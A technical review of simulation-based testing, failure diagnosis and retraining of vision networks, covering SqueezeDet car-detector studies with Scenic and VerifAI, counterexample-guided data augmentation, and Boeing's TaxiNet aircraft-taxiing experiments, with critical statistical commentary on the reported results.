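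The result is promising for VerifAI, whose semantic features also have meaningful names, but those names may not help predict a perception network's mistakes. A language model could easily guess that full throttle leads to speeding, but it might struggle to guess which combination of lighting, angle and background makes a network miss a car.

### Cones in front of an orange car

VerifAI's best-known counterexample is the crash described earlier, in which the network missed the traffic cones in front of an orange vehicle. The specification requires the ego to keep a minimum distance from the cones and not to overshoot when it changes lanes. The lane change includes a reaction time because it represents a human driver responding to the network's warning.

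Dreossi and colleagues generated a scene with Scenic and then used active samplers to search for small changes to it that lowered ρ. In the counterexample, the ego changed lanes too late and hit the vehicle. The controller worked as designed. It starts the lane change at an estimated distance of 15 m, but the network didn't provide that estimate in time.

The search may have been limited to a narrow range of colours. *Basic Usage* includes a feature space for what appears to be the same test. On a scale from 0 to 1, it limits the vehicle's colour to 0.5–1 for red, 0.25–0.75 for green and 0–0.5 for blue. These limits include orange and brown but exclude white, black and bright blue. If the experiment used the same limits, someone had probably already suspected that a vehicle similar in colour to the cones would cause trouble. Finding a scene in which it did is still useful, but less impressive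 than picking out orange from all possible colours.

Dreossi and colleagues conclude that the network cannot detect the cones when the car behind them is orange. The paper shows one such crash and doesn't give failure rates for other colours. The search also varied other features, so the clearest check would be to repeat the run and change only the car's colour, to silver, much as the earlier study of the emergency brake moved only the obstacle.

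## Finding and repairing errors in a car detector

The network that missed the traffic cones was based on SqueezeDet, a neural network that locates cars and other objects in camera images fast enough for use while driving. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers used SqueezeDet in several studies of how to find a detector's errors and correct them by retraining. Newer detectors have since replaced it in research, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods with newer networks and image generators.

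These experiments test the network without a controller or a vehicle. The program that generates each picture also determines where the cars go, so it can supply the correct answer for that picture, and the experiments don't need a general specification of what it means to see cars correctly.

### Precision and recall

For each image, SqueezeDet outputs a set of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. A box counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true box around a car is greater than 0.5. Intersection over union is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size but shifted sideways by a third of its width has a value of (2/3)/(4/3) = 0.5, so it just fails.

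Let tp be the number of correct boxes, fp the number of boxes that match no car, and fn the number of cars without a matching box. Then

precision = tp / (tp + fp) and recall = tp / (tp + fn).

Precision is the share of the network's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the cars that the network finds. If an image shows four cars and the network draws five boxes, three of them correct, precision is 3/5 = 60% and recall is 3/4 = 75%. The percentages below are averages over the images in a test set.

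### Sunny noon and rainy midnight

Fremont and colleagues began with very general Scenic programs for scenes with one to four cars. The scenes could be set at any time of day, and the cars could be anywhere on the road as long as they faced within 10 degrees of the direction of traffic. The researchers used Grand Theft Auto V to generate 1,000 images for each number of cars and trained SqueezeDet on all 4,000. Because their map of the game's roads was imprecise, some images showed a car on a sidewalk or a median, and they removed these by hand.

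On 200 new images from the same programs, the network had a precision of 83.1% and a recall of 92.6%. Fremont and colleagues then tested it with the time and weather held fixed. At noon in sunshine, precision was 85.7% and recall was 94.3%. At midnight in rain, precision fell to 72.8%, while recall was 92.8%. The network therefore found nearly as many cars on rainy nights but drew more false boxes, about 37 for every 100 correct ones, compared with about 17 at noon in sunshine.

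Fremont and colleagues suggest that the training set contained too few rainy nights, since rain is less likely than sunshine in their default distribution. Rainy nights may also be harder regardless of the amount of training data. Retraining with more of them would have helped separate the two explanations, but the researchers used a different hard case for that experiment. They also changed the time and the weather together, so the result doesn't show whether darkness or rain reduced performance more.

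### Partly hidden cars

The hard case was one car partly hiding another. Fremont and colleagues used the short program described earlier to generate 250 such images for training and 200 for testing.

The rest of the training data came from another source. Johnson-Roberson, Barto and colleagues (2016), in *Driving in the Matrix*, had published a large set of images from the same game, which they collected by letting the game's own software drive around. Fremont and colleagues trained SqueezeDet on 5,000 of these images. They then replaced a random 5% of them with the 250 images of partly hidden cars and trained it again. They repeated this eight times with different random selections:

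| Test images and measure (%) | Trained on 5,000 original images | Trained on 4,750 original images and 250 of hidden cars |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set, precision | 72.9 ± 3.7 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| Original test set, recall | 37.1 ± 2.1 | 37.0 ± 1.6 |
| Hidden cars, precision | 62.8 ± 6.1 | 68.9 ± 3.2 |
| Hidden cars, recall | 65.7 ± 4.0 | 67.3 ± 2.4 |

Recall is much lower on the original test set, presumably because those images can contain many cars, while the others always contain two.

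Precision on hidden cars rose by 6.1 points, which is no more than the spread between runs on the original data. If the ± figures are standard deviations, a single run without any hidden-car images would reach 68.9% about one time in six. The averages over eight runs are more reliable. The standard error of their difference is

√(6.1²/8 + 3.2²/8) ≈ 2.4 points,

so a 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 11 points. The improvement in precision is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The rise of 1.6 points in recall could easily be chance.

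Average precision, which combines precision and recall across confidence thresholds, gives stronger evidence. On hidden cars it rose from 61.7 ± 2.2 to 65.8 ± 1.2, a gain of more than four standard errors. On the original test set it stayed at about 36, so the new images did little or no harm there.

The researchers also ran a version using only Scenic images, starting from 1,000 general images of two cars. Replacing 20% of them with images of hidden cars raised recall on hidden cars from 82.1 ± 1.4% to 89.7 ± 1.4%. Replacing 30% gave almost the same result (90.1 ± 1.8%), and recall on ordinary two-car images stayed at about 96%.

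Together, these results show that a small share of well-chosen images can improve a detector on a hard case without making the training set larger. But the test images came from the same program as the new training images, with the same range of distances and sideways shifts, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network also got better at detecting a car behind a truck or a wall. The original data already contained many overlapping cars, so comparing the Scenic images with 250 extra images of that kind would also have been useful.

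### One car reported as three

In another experiment, Fremont and colleagues started from a single mistake by the network trained on the 4,000 general images. The image showed one car from behind, at a slight angle, and the network drew three boxes. One was correct, so precision was 33.3% and recall was 100%.

To find the cause, the researchers wrote nine programs that kept some features of the scene fixed and varied others. They generated 150 images from each:

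| | What varied | Precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car model and colour | 80.3 |
| 2 | background | 50.5 |
| 3 | position and angle, slightly | 62.8 |
| 4 | position, but always close to the camera | 53.1 |
| 5 | position, with the same apparent angle | 58.9 |
| 6 | position and angle, without limits | 67.5 |
| 7 | background, car model and colour | 61.3 |
| 8 | position, but close and with the same apparent angle | 52.4 |
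| 9 | position, but close, and car model | 58.6 |

Recall was at least 98.6% in every variant, so nearly all the errors were extra boxes. If a feature contributed to the original error, changing it should usually raise precision. Changing the model and colour (variant 1) raised precision most, almost to the network's general level of 83.1%. Changing the background (variant 2) raised it least. The program changed the background by moving the camera and car together to other places on the map, which kept the car's position and angle in the picture.

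Fremont and colleagues then compared variants that differ in one respect. Letting the angle vary raised precision from 58.9% to 67.5% (variants 5 and 6), so the angle mattered. Keeping the car close lowered precision from 58.9% to 52.4% (variants 5 and 8), so closeness seemed to matter too. Among close cars, varying the model raised precision only from 53.1% to 58.6% (variants 4 and 9), and they concluded that the model had little effect there.

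These last two conclusions are less secure. They rest on a difference of 6.5 points, taken as evidence that closeness matters, and one of 5.5 points, taken as a small effect of the model. If precision typically varies by about 30 points from image to image, chance alone would produce differences of 3 or 4 points between variants. The comparisons are not precise enough to justify treating the two effects so differently.

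The background also mattered more than variant 2 suggests. Variants 1 and 7 both change the model and colour, but variant 7 also changes the background, and its precision is 19 points lower. Most cars were apparently easy to detect against the original background. The mistake therefore seems to have come from a combination of features, and varying one feature at a time can hide such combinations.

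### Retraining without copying the failure

Retraining on a failure can cause the network to overfit, which means it learns the details of the training images instead of what they have in common. A network trained on hundreds of slightly altered copies of one picture may learn to draw a single box around that car but still draw extra boxes around others. It may also get worse on other kinds of images if the copies replace more varied ones.

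Fremont and colleagues compared three ways of replacing 400 of the 4,000 training images and tested the resulting detectors on 400 general images. With no images replaced, precision was 82.9% and recall was 92.7%.

- Classical augmentation altered the misclassified picture itself, by cropping 10 to 20% from each side, sometimes flipping it, and blurring it. Precision fell to 78.7%.
- A Scenic program for close cars at a shallow angle gave 84.0%.
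- A broader program for close cars at any angle gave 87.4%.

The researchers deliberately did not fix the car's model in either program. Precision rose with the variety of the new images, which fits their explanation that the less varied sets caused overfitting. With the broadest set, false boxes per 100 correct ones fell from about 21 to 14, and recall fell slightly, to 91.6%.

The gap between 87.4% and 78.7% makes Scenic look better than a fairer comparison would. Engineers usually crop and blur images across a whole training set, but this baseline did so with only one picture and discarded 400 varied images to make room. The gain of 4.5 points over the original network is a better measure of Scenic's benefit. Fremont and colleagues give no spread over repeated runs for this experiment, so the 1.1-point gain from the narrower program could easily be noise. They also report results only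 for the whole test set, so readers can't tell whether the retrained network drew one box on the original car.

Testing, diagnosis and retraining later became the steps of the study of the aircraft taxiing network.

### Counterexample-guided data augmentation

Writing variants by hand takes an engineer's time. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues automated the search for failures and the choice of training images. Their image generator pasted cars onto roads, using 36 pictures of cars and 35 of roads. For each road, a user marked the area where cars could go and gave the size of a car at the area's near and far edges. The generator calculated the sizes in between, so that distant cars looked smaller.

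Each image corresponds to a point in a semantic feature space with 14 dimensions: the background, the models and positions of up to three cars, and the picture's brightness, sharpness, contrast and colour. The algorithm repeats these steps:

1. A sampler picks a point in the feature space.
2. The generator renders the image and calculates the correct boxes.
3. The network processes the image.
4. If precision or recall is below 75%, the image is a counterexample. The algorithm keeps it and adds its features to the error table.
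5. Once there are enough counterexamples, the researchers add them to the training set and retrain the network.

With at most three cars in an image, missing one is always enough to make the image a counterexample. The whole procedure can then start again with the retrained network.

#### What the error table contains

A row of the error table might describe a Toyota in a tunnel, with a brightness of 0.9 and the car's coordinates. Some columns hold features that the sampler controls directly, while others, such as car colour or road type, hold descriptions that a user attached to the pictures.

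For categories, unlike numbers, the analysis counts which combinations occur most often. Among 500 counterexamples, 13 showed a forest road with one white car facing away and the other cars facing the camera. Dreossi and colleagues infer that the network does not detect white cars driving away on forest roads. Thirteen cases are weak support for that, especially without a count of how often the same combination appeared in images that the network got right.

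For numerical features, the paper uses principal component analysis to find the direction in which the counterexamples vary most. It interprets the result in two opposite ways. It first explains that a feature with a large coefficient in this direction is a "don't care", because failures occur whatever the feature's value. It then concludes from large coefficients for a car's sideways position, brightness and contrast that the network is sensitive to them. The first reading makes more sense, because if failures happen at every level of brightness, brightness alone doesn't explain them.

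VerifAI later included this method. In the toolkit's paper, Dreossi and colleagues describe three ways to choose images for retraining from the error table:

- Random selection takes rows at random, so the new images represent all the failures found.
- Nearest selection takes the k rows most similar to one another. This concentrates on one kind of failure and has a higher risk of overfitting.
- Principal component analysis generates new points along the direction in which the failures vary most, instead of reusing existing rows.

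They give no separate results for the three, so the experiments don't show which works best.

#### Comparison with standard augmentation

The 2018 experiments compared different samplers. SqueezeDet first trained on 1,500 images from the generator and reached a precision and recall of about 98% on 750 others. Each sampler then found 1,500 counterexamples, half for training and half for testing. The baseline, standard augmentation, cropped, flipped and blurred half of the original training images. These are the results on a test set with an equal mix of counterexamples from all the samplers, averaged over five experiments:

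| Added to the 1,500 training images | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 64.1 | 76.3 |
| standard augmentation | 69.9 | 81.4 |
| counterexamples, uniform sampling | 77.0 | 88.2 |
| counterexamples, Halton sampling | 79.8 | 88.3 |
| counterexamples, cross-entropy sampling | 78.4 | 78.7 |
| counterexamples, uniform sampling with a minimum distance | 76.7 | 88.2 |

The minimum distance in the last row keeps the images varied. The sampler required any two images to be at least 0.5 apart. The distance between two images is the ordinary distance between their numerical features, plus one for each difference in background or car model. Cross-entropy sampling improved recall least, perhaps because it concentrates on a few similar failures. Halton sampling did best overall, which Dreossi and colleagues attribute to its more varied images.

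All the counterexample methods beat standard augmentation in precision, but the test favours them because it contains only images that the original network got wrong. Any other network would probably do better than the original on these images, even one trained on the same data from a different random start. A useful control would have added 750 ordinary images from the generator, to separate the effect of counterexamples from that of extra data. Standard augmentation is only a partial control, because it produces altered copies of existing images and no new scenes.

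The error table also made the search more efficient. The most common car models in it were a white Porsche, a yellow Corvette and a light green Fiat, and the most common backgrounds were a forest bridge, an indoor car park and a city centre. When the researchers restricted the sampler to regions like these, it found 329 counterexamples in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for uniform sampling and 287 for Halton sampling. Retraining with 250 of the new images gave a precision of 76.6% and a recall of 88.1% on the mixed test set. With uniform sampling, it had taken 750 images to do about as well.

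#### Repeating the loop

Dreossi and colleagues also ran the loop three times with uniform sampling. Precision on the original test set rose from 98.5% to 99.7%, and recall rose from 98.4% to 99.7%. Any overfitting was therefore too slight to make the retrained networks worse on ordinary images from the generator.

The detector's precision on the first round's counterexamples rose from 69.6% to 86.5% over two rounds of retraining, then fell slightly to 83.8% after the third.

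Finding counterexamples took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. The researchers stopped the fourth search after more than 50 hours. They describe the growing difficulty as an informal measure of increasing assurance. This is reasonable for images from their generator, since a longer search at the same speed means failures have become rarer. But the measure covers only the generator's 14 features, 35 roads and 36 cars.

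### Turning failures into rules

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019), in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging*, automated the diagnosis that Fremont and colleagues had done with hand-written variants. Their method looks for rules that predict errors from a scene's semantic features, then adds those rules to the Scenic program so that it generates mostly scenes on which the detector fails.

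They trained SqueezeDet on 10,000 images from Grand Theft Auto V and wrote Scenic programs for four traffic situations. For each situation, they generated 950 images to find rules and another 950 to test those rules. An image counted as correct if its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), was above 0.8. The image in which the detector reported one car as three would score 2 × 0.333 × 1 / 1.333 = 0.5 and count as incorrect.

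Two methods produced the rules. A decision tree splits all the images by one feature at a time, for example by whether the car is nearer or further than 11 m, to separate correct from incorrect detections. The anchors method starts from one image and finds a few conditions that make the same result very likely, whatever the other features are. Testing those conditions with the game would have been slow, so Kim and colleagues trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees, to predict the detector's result from the features.

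In the first situation, a car has driven onto a striped traffic island, 5 to 20 m from the camera. The rule for failures requires it to be within 8.84 m and to be one particular model, with a further limit on its x coordinate. The distance condition takes one line of Scenic:

`require (distance from ego to otherCar) <= 8.84`

Kim and colleagues generated 500 new images from each revised program to check the rules:

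| Situation | Main conditions in the failure rule | Failures before (%) | Failures after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| car on a traffic island | close to the camera, one model | 34.7 | 87.2 |
| one car hiding another at a junction | nearer car within 11.3 m, after 7:30, most weather types | 27.7 | 44.9 |
| three cars merging, with the sun ahead | before 8:00, certain weather, heading and colour | 38.3 | 83.4 |
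| car cutting in while an oncoming car crosses the centre line | three particular models, narrow colour ranges | 10.4 | 57.3 |

Rules for success also improved the results. In the first situation, requiring the car to be more than about 11 m away raised the share of correct detections from 65.3% to 89.4%. The network's worse performance on nearer cars is consistent with Fremont and colleagues' earlier finding that SqueezeDet drew extra boxes around close cars.

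With 500 images per program, these increases are far too large to be chance. But some rules are much more useful than others. "Close to the camera" can help a developer decide what kind of training data to add. The rule for the fourth situation requires three specific car models, limits on the green and blue values of one car's paint, and limits on the red value of another's. If the program picks car models and colours evenly from the full ranges, only about one scene in 180,000 meets all these conditions. The paper reports that this rule covers 87% of the feature space, which seems incompatible with fixing three car models.

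The failure rules also missed most failures. Kim and colleagues report very low recall on the test images, and zero for some rules. A rule can therefore identify a small group of scenes in which the detector usually fails without explaining its other failures. Retraining on such a group would bring back the risk of overfitting. Kim and colleagues suggest using the revised programs for retraining, but their experiments only measure how often those programs produce failures.

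Kim and colleagues also grouped images by which neurons were active in one of the network's layers, and used the groups as extra labels. These labels generally improved the rules for correct detections. They were less helpful for failures, because no pattern of activity covered more than 28% of the failures in any situation.

The camera's position and direction were fixed in all four programs. In the second situation, the game added pedestrians at random near the camera, and the network often misclassified them as cars. Scenic could not remove these pedestrians or record where they were, so no rule could include them. This may explain why the second rule was the weakest.

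### From rendered images to photographs

None of these experiments tested a repaired detector on photographs. Dreossi and colleagues used only generated images so that the training, test and counterexample sets would come from the same source, and they left real images for future work.

Johnson-Roberson and colleagues had already trained a detector entirely on images from Grand Theft Auto V and tested it on KITTI, a collection of photographs of real streets. It did better than the same type of network trained on real photographs with human labels, so game images can teach a network something about real cars. But this result concerns a large, general training set. A failure found by a search may depend on a feature of the rendering, such as an unrealistic reflection, and correcting it would then not improve detection in photographs.

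Engineers can check whether a failure in simulation also happens in the real world by rebuilding the scene physically, as researchers did on a test track with the self-driving software Apollo, but this takes a lot of work. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes searching existing photographs for the scene instead. Many driving datasets record the position, heading and type of every object, and the paper's algorithm uses these labels to check whether a Scenic program could have generated the recorded scene. An engineer can then run the detector on the matching photographs and see whether it fails there too.

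For a program that places a car 4 to 10 m ahead of the ego, the algorithm first checks that the recorded ego is on a road. It then checks whether another car is in the right place relative to the ego, and finally whether the scene meets the `require` conditions. It must try different ways of matching the objects in the program to those in the photograph, so its running time grows quickly with the number of objects.

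In a test on 700 photographs from Boston, the algorithm found every image that three people had unanimously chosen for five scenarios, and some that they had missed. It also returned eight wrong images for one scenario, because the dataset's labels put pedestrians in an intersection when they were on the sidewalk. Neither the people nor the algorithm found an example of a car cutting in from the right. The method is thus least likely to find a match for rare situations, which are the ones engineers rely on simulation most to study.

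Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) extended the method to video in *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs* and classified 16 of 20 clips correctly. Errors in the labels, such as a left turn recorded partly as a right turn, caused the mistakes. Both studies tested the search for matching data but did not run a detector on the matches. According to the 2025 paper, it is still unknown whether simulated failures recur in reality.

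### Generated failure data in 2025 and 2026

Newer work often replaces the game or the pasted cars with a generative model, which produces realistic images from text or fills in part of a photograph. The instructions given to the model then specify the semantic features. *SafeFix* (2025), which repairs image classifiers, uses a template with slots for an object's colour, texture, position and size, and for the background, lighting, time of day and perspective.

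Researchers have also applied the loop of testing and retraining to networks that plan a car's movements. In *CorrectAD* (2025), a software agent analyses the failures of such a network and writes requirements for new training data. A video generator produces matching scenes, and the planner trains on the old and new data together. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a framework that retests the driving model after every round and uses the new failures to decide what to generate next, much as Dreossi and colleagues did with SqueezeDet.

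*Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tests current detectors such as Grounding DINO, which can search for any object a user names. A generative model added objects to photographs of roads. By one overall measure, the generated objects were about as challenging as real ones, but average precision fell to 19% and average recall to 33%. Generated images can thus expose errors in newer detectors too. The drop could mean that these detectors would also miss real objects of the same kind, or only that the generated objects looked odd.

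*RailSyn* (2026), on detecting foreign objects on railway tracks, separates two easily confused questions: whether generated images add information missing from the real training set, and whether a detector trained on them does better on real scenes. The SqueezeDet studies did not answer either question for photographs.

Félix, Dehban and Ventura (2026), in *Synthetic Augmentation for Data-Scarce Object Detection*, examined the second question on six collections of real images, including road traffic, underwater scenes and medical scans. They trained the detector YOLOv7 on 200 real images from each collection, and then added 50, 100 or 200 images in which a generative model had redrawn an object. They scored the detector by mean average precision, averaged over stricter and looser requirements for how well a box must fit the object.

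The researchers used validation images to choose the best number of images to add to each collection. With those additions, the score on held-out real images rose in four collections and fell in two, and the average gain was 3.0 points. Medical scans gained most, at 10.2 points, while road traffic fell from 44.8 to 42.0. Road traffic also got worse on the validation images with all three numbers of added images.

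Félix and colleagues also compared ways of deciding which objects to redraw. One gave priority to object sizes, shapes and positions that were rare in the training set. Another multiplied that priority by a measure of the detector's weakness on each class:

W = 0.5 × (1 − AP) + 0.5 × C,

where AP is the detector's average precision for the class and C is how often it confuses the class with others. This is similar in spirit to guiding the search with an error table. On the validation images, it raised the score by an average of 1.0 point, compared with 2.9 points for choosing objects at random.

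The comparison is too noisy to establish that random choice is better. Each condition had only three training runs, and in one collection the change in score varied by more than 30 points between runs. The measure also describes weakness on a whole class, such as "car", while Fremont and colleagues identified a weakness on close cars within that class. Still, the result is a reason for any study of failure-guided training to include random selection as a baseline and to test the retrained detector on photographs.

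Generated images may still help on road traffic, despite the drop. Félix and colleagues cite two earlier methods with reported gains on the same collection of 21.3 points from 500 added images and 2.8 points from 5,000, though the test procedures differed. Redrawing part of a photograph can also make labels wrong, a problem that game images don't have. The new object keeps the old object's box, which no longer fits if the generative model draws the object smaller or in a slightly different place.

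## Boeing's TaxiNet aircraft taxiing system

TaxiNet is an experimental system that uses camera images to steer an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. Boeing developed it for a project of DARPA, the US defence research agency. In 2020, Fremont and colleagues, a team from two Californian universities and Boeing, used Scenic and VerifAI to test it, diagnose its failures and retrain it. Unlike the car detector experiments, which used single pictures, this work ran the network in a closed loop, where its output affects the images it receives next.

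The camera sits on the right wing and faces forward. The network uses each image to estimate the cross-track error (CTE), which is how far the plane is to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between the plane's direction and the centreline. A handwritten controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network has 24 layers.

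### The 1.5-metre rule

Boeing's main requirement was that the plane stay within 1.5 m of the centreline. As a formula, with CTE measured as a distance to either side, this is

φ_always = □ (CTE ≤ 1.5).

A plane that starts 8 m from the centreline violates φ_always immediately. Fremont and colleagues wanted to include such starts, so they also wrote a weaker formula:

φ_eventually = ◇_[0,10] □ (CTE ≤ 1.5).

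At some moment in the first 10 seconds, the plane must be within 1.5 m of the centreline, and it must stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds. This amounts to requiring that the plane be within 1.5 m at every moment from 10 seconds on, so

ρ = 1.5 − (largest CTE between 10 and 30 seconds).

The success rates below all refer to φ_eventually.

### Six parameters

The tests ran in the flight simulator X-Plane. A Scenic program described the conditions with six parameters:

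| Parameter | Range |
|---|---|
| Starting distance along the runway | 0 to 2,000 m |
| Starting offset from the centreline | up to 8 m to either side |
| Starting heading | up to 30 degrees to either side |
| Time of day | 6 am to 6 pm |
| Clouds | six types, from clear to stormy |
| Rain | none, or 25 to 100% |

The program draws the first four uniformly and independently. It draws clouds and rain together, because some cloud types cannot produce rain. With probability 2/3 there is no rain, and all six cloud types are equally likely. Otherwise, the amount of rain is uniform between 25% and 100%, and the program picks only from the cloud types that can produce rain. A clear sky therefore comes up in one run in nine (2/3 × 1/6). The lower limit for rain is 25% because X-Plane seemed not to render rain below about that level.

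Fremont and colleagues had also varied a tire mark on the runway but removed it after finding that it made almost no difference. They chose the other ranges so that a plane could always reach the centreline within 10 seconds.

Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. After a first round of experiments, they learned the training settings, trained their own copy of the network and repeated the experiments on it. The published results come from this copy and are qualitatively similar to those from the first round.

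### Dim light, a crossing runway and a shadow

TaxiNet satisfied φ_eventually in only 55% of over 4,000 random runs, and in 9.1% the plane left the runway entirely. Failures were so common that random sampling was enough to find them, but explaining them was harder. VerifAI had recorded the parameters and ρ for every run, so Fremont and colleagues plotted ρ against each parameter.

TaxiNet did well in the late morning but consistently failed in the early morning, which the researchers attribute to dim light. Performance was similar along the runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 m, where ρ fell to about −30 and the plane was more than 30 m from the centreline. The airport map shows that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 m, and in the simulated images the centreline and edge markings disappear there. If starting positions are uniformly distributed, about 7.5% of runs begin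 in that stretch, so the crossing could account for most of the runs that left the runway.

TaxiNet also has no other information to use at the crossing. *Filtering Framework for Aircraft Localization During Taxiing Using Semantic Segmentation* (2026) points out that TaxiNet estimates the plane's offset from the centreline but not its position on the airport, so it cannot predict that the markings are about to end.

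The effect of clouds depended on the time of day. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark stratus clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Too much brightness could not explain the 2 pm result, since TaxiNet did very well at noon, the brightest time. When the researchers compared images from different hours, they noticed that the plane's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, though clouds make the shadow much fainter.

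To test whether the shadow was the cause, they wrote a Scenic program that kept the sky clear and the starting position fixed, and varied only the time of day. They chose the times with the Halton sampler and ran the tests twice, once with shadows and once with shadows turned off in X-Plane. Performance fluctuated strongly in the afternoon with shadows on, but the fluctuations disappeared with shadows off.

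This is much better evidence than the plots alone. Only about one run in nine had a clear sky, so there were fewer than 20 clear-sky runs for each half hour of the day, and some of the irregularity in the plots could have been chance. The other two explanations are plausible but were not tested this way. For the crossing, one could have painted the missing centreline into the simulated scene and repeated the runs.

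### True positions in place of the network

A failure of the whole system can come from the network, the controller or both. To find the source, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failing runs but gave the controller the plane's true CTE and heading error from the simulator instead of the network's estimates. Every run then satisfied φ_eventually, so they concluded that the network's wrong estimates had caused all the failures.

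The method works with any system whose parts exchange quantities that the simulator can provide exactly, and it doesn't require access to the network's internals. But it only shows that the controller is good enough when its inputs are perfect. A controller that ignored sudden jumps in the estimates might have kept the plane on the runway in some of the same runs, even with the original network. Engineers could therefore try to fix either the controller or the network, and Fremont and colleagues chose to retrain the network.

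### Three retrained versions

They first generated a new training set from the same Scenic program that they had used for testing, with one image per sampled situation. A second version used the Halton sampler to choose the situations, and a third used a modified program that concentrated on the problem areas. The size of the training set and the training settings stayed the same as for the original:

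| Version | Training images | Satisfied φ_eventually (%) | Left the runway (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's choice | 55 | 9.1 |
| Generic | random samples from the test program | 82 | 3.9 |
| Halton | the same program, sampled evenly | 83 | 0.6 |
| Specialised | mostly from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86 | 0.5 |

The largest gain, from 55% to 82%, came from training on a broad range of conditions that the Scenic program already described before the first test, so it did not depend on finding any failures. The dependence on time of day and clouds also disappeared.

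With about 4,000 runs per version, the difference between 82% and 83% could be due to chance. The drop from 3.9% to 0.6% in the share of runs that left the runway is far too large to be explained that way. However, the paper gives results for only one trained network of each kind, so some of the Halton version's advantage may come from a lucky training run.

Neither the generic nor the Halton version could handle the crossing. For the specialised version, the researchers changed how often the program placed the plane in each part of the runway:

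| Distance along the runway | Original share of images (%) | Specialised share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–400 m | 20 | 35 |
| 400–1,200 m | 40 | 10 |
| 1,200–1,600 m | 20 | 50 |
| 1,600–2,000 m | 20 | 5 |

Near the crossing, the specialised version rarely left the runway, but it typically strayed several metres from the centreline, breaking the 1.5 m rule. Over the rest of the runway, it did worse than the other two retrained versions. The stretches from 400 to 1,200 m and from 1,600 to 2,000 m had only a quarter as many training images as before. Fremont and colleagues suggest that a larger training set might avoid this trade-off.

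The overall rate of 86% also makes the remaining problem look smaller than it would be in use. Only a small share of the 30-second tests take the plane through the crossing, but an aircraft taxiing the whole length of this runway always passes through it.

### Learning where the failures are

The researchers wrote the specialised program by hand after looking at the plots. They also used VerifAI's cross-entropy sampler to produce such a program automatically, by searching the generic version for failures. The sampler put 79% of the probability on starting distances of 1,400 to 1,600 m, 16% on 1,200 to 1,400 m and 5% on 0 to 200 m. The plots showed the worst performance at these same distances, which the sampler found without anyone pointing them out.

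Training on the learned distribution was less successful. Fremont and colleagues took the generic version, enlarged its training and validation sets by 20% with one of three kinds of images, and trained it further:

| Added images | Satisfied φ_eventually (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 82 |
| more from the generic program | 85 |
| from the learned failure distribution | 82 |
| from the crossing only (1,350–1,550 m) | 73 |

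Adding ordinary images helped most, and adding images of the crossing made the network considerably worse. The proportion of crossing images cannot explain why this network did worse than the specialised version, which reached 86%, because about a quarter of the training images for both came from between 1,350 and 1,550 m. The specialised version used a newly generated training set and an ordinary validation set, whereas the other network continued from an earlier one and had extra crossing images in its validation set too. Either difference might explain the gap, as might chance. As with the car detector, a method that concentrates on failures needs a comparison with the same number of ordinary images.

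### One runway in one simulator

All the training images for the retrained versions and all the tests came from X-Plane and closely related Scenic programs, so the improvement to 86% applies to conditions like those in training. The study used one runway, so it does not show whether the retrained networks would follow a centreline at another airport or cross an intersection with a different layout. It also did not test them on photographs.

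The percentages also do not estimate how often TaxiNet would fail in real taxiing, because half of the runs began more than 4 m from the centreline and half at an angle of more than 15 degrees, which should be rare for an aircraft already following the line. Fremont and colleagues call TaxiNet a simple prototype not intended for deployment, and consider a failure rate of 14% clearly too high for a safety-critical system. They completed only one round of testing and retraining.

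### Disturbed images

Other researchers have tested different methods on the taxiing problem, often with smaller networks. In *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) reduced each image from 200 × 360 colour pixels to 8 × 16 greyscale pixels. They trained a small network on these images to steer a simulated Cessna Caravan at 5 m/s. In 400 ordinary runs, the plane was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds. These runs took place between 9 am and 3 pm, which excluded the early morning, when Boeing's network had performed badly.

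The researchers then looked for the most likely sequence of image disturbances that would take the plane more than 10 m from the centre. Once per second, a verification tool computed the disturbance that changed the steering most without altering any pixel by more than a limit δ. A tree search chose the direction of each steering change. With pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the search found no failure at δ = 0.027. It found a failure that took 26 steps at δ = 0.028 and one that took 11 steps at δ = 0.04. A controller that is accurate in ordinary tests can thus still be sensitive to small changes that persist for many seconds. *GUARDIAN* (2026) presents a safety filter against such attacks on the taxiing aircraft.

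### Working backwards from the runway's edge

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, computed which starting positions lead off the runway without simulating a run from each one. They divided the plane's offset, distance along the runway and heading into 101 values each, which gives about a million combinations. For each combination, X-Plane rendered one image, and they recorded the steering command that followed from it. Since they knew how the plane moves under each command, they could then work backwards from the edge of the runway to find all the states that eventually lead there. For each starting state x, the calculation gives

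V(x) = the minimum over time of (10 − |offset|),

and the plane leaves the runway if V(x) ≤ 0. This is the robustness of the rule "always stay within 10 m of the centreline", computed for every starting state at once.

The unsafe region was especially large around 110 m along the runway. There, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and steered towards it. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a runway-coloured patch, the plane completed its task. It also succeeded from the same starting state at 9 pm, because the marking was too dark to see. But from a position near the left edge at 190 m, the plane left the runway at night because the network could not detect the centreline properly.

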